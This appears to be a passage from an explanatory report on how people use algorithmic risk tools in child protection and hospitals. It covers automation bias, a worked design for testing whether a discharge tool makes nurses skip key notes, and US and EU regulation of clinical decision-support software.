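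The finding still matters despite the objection. Officials who defend the tool by saying that workers can override it need to know what effect the overrides have, and that requires some comparison with the tool's own ranking.

A working paper by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan instead compared the county before and after it adopted the tool, and reported that racial disparities narrowed afterward. Two of the three had helped to develop the tool. Both findings could be true, because workers with the tool may produce smaller disparities than the tool would alone and than workers did before.

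A smaller racial gap doesn't prove that the decisions were better, either. Workers could narrow it by investigating more white families who pose no danger. Cheng and colleagues' results were less clear for accuracy than for disparity. Accuracy is also hard to measure, because researchers can learn what a home visit would find only when a call worker chose to send someone. De-Arteaga and colleagues discuss this problem in their work on hotline data. If workers consistently dismiss one kind of report, the records will contain almost no evidence about whether they were right.

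### A randomised trial in child protection

Grimon and Mills avoided some of these difficulties in *Better Together?*, a randomised trial at another American child-protection agency. Teams deciding whether to investigate reports of maltreatment saw a risk score for some reports but not others. The researchers compared what happened to the children, using the agency's records and also hospital records, which cover families whom nobody investigated.

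Children whose reports came with a score had roughly 30% fewer hospital stays for injuries. The teams didn't simply follow the score when deciding which families to investigate. Grimon and Mills suggest, based on notes of the teams' discussions, that the score let them concentrate on other information in the report.

If so, the teams roughly followed the adjustment method, relying on the tool for the family's past and focusing their own effort on what it couldn't cover. This would be the opposite of what happened in the automation bias experiments, where people given advice searched less for other evidence. The explanation is less certain than the result, because the researchers randomised the score but not what people talked about. Injuries serious enough for a hospital stay are also rare, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The trial still provides better evidence than most studies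 do that a person and a tool can complement each other, because it measured harm to children rather than agreement with a score.

### Combinations against the better of the two

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. On average, people and AI together did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

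An organisation could honestly cite either number. A hospital whose doctors work unaided would expect to gain from adding a tool. A hospital that could legally and safely let the tool decide might do better still, at least on the outcome the experiment measured. In the radiology experiment, however, the AI's help did not improve on unaided work.

The average covers very different cases. Combinations tended to show performance losses in tasks where people chose among fixed options, and to do better in tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image. The combination usually beat both people and AI alone when people were better than the AI at the task, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One plausible reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong.

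Many laboratory tasks also give the person and the AI the same material, so the person has little information that the AI lacks. The meta-analysis may therefore understate what a call worker or a ward doctor can add.

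## Testing for structural bias, and the rules on inputs

A hospital can measure in advance whether its staff will make up for what a tool leaves out, but the usual audit of the model doesn't do this. Suppose a tool scores patients about to go home on their chance of returning to the same hospital within 30 days, using facts such as age, blood results, number of medicines and past admissions. It labels the top 200 of every 1,000 patients "high risk" and the rest "low risk", and a nurse then decides who gets a home visit.

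An auditor compares the scores with the records and finds the tool calibrated for both sexes and every age and ethnic group. The tool passes the audit, but it could still mislead the nurses in three ways. Patients who die at home never come back, so they are recorded as successes. The tool has no field for whether anyone at home can help. And a nurse who sees "low risk" may not open the notes and read a colleague's entry saying that the patient has no one at home who can help.

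The first two faults are in the records, and the third appears only when somebody uses the tool. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, notes that two systems with identical technical performance may produce entirely different outcomes, depending on how clinicians interact with them. It cites Sendak and colleagues, who concluded from their own experience of deploying such systems that most failures came from interaction and organisational factors. *AI in the hands of imperfect users* likewise argues that bias in algorithms has had much more attention than bias in their users.

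### A test in five steps

The test begins with a list of facts that experts use and the tool lacks. The hospital asks experienced nurses to talk through recent discharges without seeing the tool's labels, and notes every fact that changed their minds. Suppose they name 14 facts, of which the tool uses eight. Four of the others, including help at home, are in the nursing notes, and two are nowhere in the record. Experts may name facts that make no difference and omit ones they use without noticing. Alur and colleagues' swapping test can show whether the nurses' decisions contain useful information beyond the tool's inputs, but not which facts supply it.

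The second step is to change the target and count how many labels change. The developer retrains the tool to predict death or readmission to any hospital, then applies both versions to the same 1,000 past patients. If 44 patients leave the high-risk group and 44 others join it, 88 labels have changed. Some would have changed even with the old target, because any retraining moves some patients near the threshold across it. If retraining on the old target with a different sample of records changes 30 labels, the new target accounts for roughly the other 58.

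The count shows how much depends on the choice of target. To judge which target is better, the hospital has to compare the patients who joined with those who left. If nine of the 44 who joined had died at home within a month, and none of the 44 who left had, the old target left out people whom the visits were meant to help.

The developer can test an input variable the same way, by removing it and counting the labels that flip. If dropping past admissions flips 120 labels, the tool relies heavily on a variable that partly measures how easily people can get to a hospital. If the tool never had the variable, nurses would first have to record it for a few hundred patients. The developer could then add it to the tool and count the labels that flip.

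Next, the hospital writes ten files of patients whom the tool labels "low risk" but who need a visit because of something in the nursing notes, which the tool can't access. In one, the patient's wife, who gives him his insulin, has just gone into hospital herself. The hospital adds ten ordinary cases in which the tool's label is right, half of them needing a visit. Without these, a nurse who ordered a visit for every patient would get a perfect score. A panel of experts decides the right answers from the complete files, without seeing the labels.

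In the fourth step, the hospital randomly assigns 40 nurses to work through all 20 files with the tool or without it. Both groups can open the notes with one click, and the software logs whether they do. In the fifth step, the hospital compares the two groups' conclusions and the evidence they consulted. The table shows one possible result.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases: correct decisions | 150 of 200 (75%) | 176 of 200 (88%) |
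| Cases with a decisive fact the tool lacks: correct decisions | 140 of 200 (70%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| The same cases: decisions made after opening the notes | 160 of 200 (80%) | 110 of 200 (55%) |
| Correct decisions among those made after opening the notes | 136 of 160 (85%) | 88 of 110 (80%) |

The tool helped with ordinary cases but did harm where it lacked the decisive fact. In those cases, nurses with the tool made 100 correct decisions, 40 fewer than nurses without it. Most of this harm seems to come from nurses not opening the notes. If nurses with the tool had opened the notes as often as the others, and their accuracy with and without the notes had stayed the same, they would have made about 133 correct decisions. That accounts for 33 of the 40, leaving only about seven for nurses who read the decisive fact and discounted it. The hospital should therefore probably start by putting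 the notes on the same screen as the label, which is a more direct remedy than telling nurses to trust the tool less.

The tool might still be worth keeping. If it lacks a decisive fact about one patient in ten, nurses using it would make 97 more correct decisions per 1,000 patients: 117 more among ordinary patients and 20 fewer among the others. A hospital that measured only the total would miss the decline in the second group.

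### How much a small test can show

Forty nurses are a small sample, even though they make 800 decisions, because a nurse who is careful in one case is likely to be careful in others. If every decision were independent, the 20-point fall would have a standard error of about 4.8 points. If the correlation between one nurse's decisions is 0.2, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, and the standard error rises to about 8 points. The true fall could then plausibly be from 4 to 36 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 10 points, the hospital would need about 100 nurses in each group, which few hospitals could spare.

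The hospital would need fewer nurses if each did half the cases with the tool and half without it, because each nurse would serve as her own comparison. But a nurse who learns from one case that the notes matter will open them in the next, with or without the tool. Adding nurses also can't make up for too few cases. With ten files, the hospital learns how its staff handle those ten, but some other omitted fact might be much easier or harder to notice.

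The test also covers only omissions that somebody listed in the first step. The missing fact is easier to find in the test cases than it often is in practice, since the hospital had to write it down somewhere. On a real ward, it may come up only in a conversation with the patient's daughter. Half of the test cases had a decisive missing fact, so nurses may have become more suspicious of the tool than they would be at work.

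A hospital could avoid most of this by hiding the label for a random half of real patients and tracking what happens to them, as researchers did with risk scores in Wisconsin's courts and in Grimon and Mills's child-protection trial. Such a trial would need far more patients, because deaths and readmissions are much rarer than wrong answers on a test. Testing with invented cases costs less and can find a problem before patients are exposed to it, but a trial is the better way to measure the problem's size.

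### Which parts of a tool the law reaches

Four sets of rules are relevant to these faults, three of them American and specific to health care. The table shows which parts of a tool each set covers.

| Rule | Target | Input variables | Display | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1557 | only through a general ban on discrimination | those that measure a protected trait | no | the hospital has to reduce the risk |
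| Source-attribute disclosure (ends 28 December 2026) | disclosed | partly disclosed | no | no |
| FDA guidance on decision-support software | no | some types of data | the basis of a recommendation | professionals treated differently from patients |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | no | no | yes | yes |

### Section 1557

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The rule that implements it (Federal Register, 2024) has a section on "patient care decision support tools". Health care providers may not use these tools to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability (McDermott Will & Emery, *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections*). The definition includes tools that aren't automated, such as paper checklists.

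Since May 2025, hospitals have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools have input variables that measure one of these traits, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule to the extent that they covered gender identity. It did not strike down the section on decision-support tools, and a June notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms the other provisions remain in force.

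The duty to search depends on what a tool's inputs measure. It clearly applies to the race terms in kidney and lung formulas, but most of the tools it covers will fall under it for other reasons. Age is a far more common input than race in the instruments that Obra and colleagues examined.

A tool can discriminate without any such variable. The program that predicted medical costs had no race variable, so the duty to search would not have covered it, although the general ban could still apply to a hospital that used it. The invented discharge tool does use age, so the hospital would have to examine it. But a hospital checking for unfairness by age could easily overlook that the tool has no field for help at home. The rule also applies only to the hospitals and insurers that use the tools, not to the companies that design them.

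### Source attributes and their removal

A hospital usually has to rely on the developer to find out whether a tool uses race or age. From January 2025, American developers of certified health-record software had to supply this information for the predictive tools they provided. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) counts 31 "source attributes", including who paid for a tool, its known risks, the data it learned from, and how well it performs. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists others that bear directly on structural bias, such as the tool's output, its intended and out-of-scope uses, and its use of demographic data and social circumstances. Users had to be able to see a plain-language description on the screen or through a link, which the California Attorney General (2026) compared to a nutrition label.

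The requirement ends on 28 December 2026. ONC, the office that certifies health-record software, issued *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a deregulatory rule known as HTI-5. According to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), the rule removes the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools and every source attribute, both for predictive tools and for tools based on published evidence. The change affects almost every American hospital, since 99% reported having certified record software in 2024.

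ONC gave its reasons for proposing the change in the Federal Register (2025). Developers had told it that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the information. ONC had no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened a source attribute, or that disclosure had led any hospital to drop a deficient algorithm. It had estimated that more transparency would save up to $3 billion over ten years on sepsis alone by leading hospitals to choose better models, but it had found no sign of this. Developers also complained that technology companies outside the certification programme could sell similar tools without disclosing anything.

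The lack of evidence on use is a weaker argument against the disclosure requirement than it seems, because the requirement had been in force for less than a year, the report about busy clinicians came from the companies that bore the cost, and hospitals rarely publish what their committees read. The complaint about unequal treatment is stronger, but it supports extending disclosure to other companies at least as much as abolishing it. ONC acknowledged that it had limited authority to treat similar technologies alike.

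The little research available suggests that clinicians want a few facts and would leave the rest to others. *Integrating Predictive Models Into Care* (2022) describes interviews with 46 clinicians, administrators, developers and other staff at one academic medical centre about a prototype label for a fictional hepatitis C model. They looked first for who had built the model and which well-known institutions used it. Clinicians particularly wanted to know whether anyone had validated it on patients like theirs. Many said they had no time to judge statistical methods and would rely on peer review or a trusted organisation. Fairness was not among their main concerns.

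The researchers then interviewed ten experts on predictive models, clinical care and health equity, who instead wanted to know what the model was for. A model that predicts high costs in order to limit treatment has very different implications from one that helps patients get treatment. Clinicians who check only a developer's reputation might never ask about the model's target and how it is used. The study recorded what people said they wanted from a label, so it can't show whether they would open one during a shift.

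Most public comments on ONC's proposal opposed removing the label, according to Nonalgorithmic, and some argued that its real readers were hospitals' governance, procurement and safety teams. That seems right. A committee that read "predicts total cost next year" could have questioned the care-management program before any patient had a score. A committee that saw antibiotics among a sepsis model's inputs could have asked whether the model was repeating doctors' suspicions. But because a label describes what is in a tool, a committee would notice the missing field for help at home only if it had already made its own list of the information nurses use.

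Hospitals can still require the information in their contracts. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that hospitals and clinicians object that this shifts the burden of vetting AI onto them. A large hospital can probably get its questions answered, but a small rural one has less bargaining power. ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule.

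HTI-5 also weakens a requirement that covered the display. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) reports that the rule drops the provisions on summative testing, in which users try out the finished software, so developers will now only have to attest to "safety-enhanced design". Such tests could reveal a misleading screen, though they did not have to compare people with and without a tool.

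### The FDA's guidance on decision-support software

The FDA regulates medical devices, and an American law of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from that category. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
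- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she need not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's guidance explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The 2022 version cited automation bias as a reason to treat software as a device if it gave a single specific answer or supported an urgent decision. It also recommended that exempt software warn users about missing or unexpected input values. Few other provisions in these rules address missing information. Such a warning helps when a blood result is absent, but not when the designers never created a field for the relevant information. Under a January 2026 revision, the FDA no longer intends to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions.

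The fourth condition, which is about the display, rests on the assumption that a professional who can check a recommendation will do so. Lyell and colleagues' students could easily check their alerts but usually followed the false ones, and explanations did not protect the participants in Benk and Miller's experiment. Software can therefore meet the condition and still mislead most of its users.

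The agency can demand evidence about devices. For software that marks suspicious areas on medical images, for example, it has long recommended studies that compare how readers perform with and without the tool, much like the fourth step of the discharge test. Exempt software does not go through that review, regardless of what it predicts or which inputs it lacks.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

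Article 14 is the only one of the four rules that is mainly about the user. It requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. The article also names automation bias and requires that they be able to "remain aware" of it, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision.

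Awareness is a weak safeguard, since faulty advice misled the physicians in the Pakistani trial despite their training. Article 14 does not require developers to measure how often users follow wrong advice, so a company could formally comply by providing a training module and an override button. Changing the form or timing of advice might work better, but the article leaves the choice of measures largely to the developer and the organisation using the system.

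The article does not cover the target or the inputs. Article 10 partly covers them by requiring developers to check their data for gaps and to state what the data are supposed to measure. A developer who had to write that past arrests are used to measure crime, or medical costs to measure illness, might notice the mismatch.

None of these duties applies yet. The Act's high-risk requirements were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, which include assessing the risk of reoffending, deciding who is eligible for public benefits, and triaging emergency patients. For AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, such as targeting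 tools.
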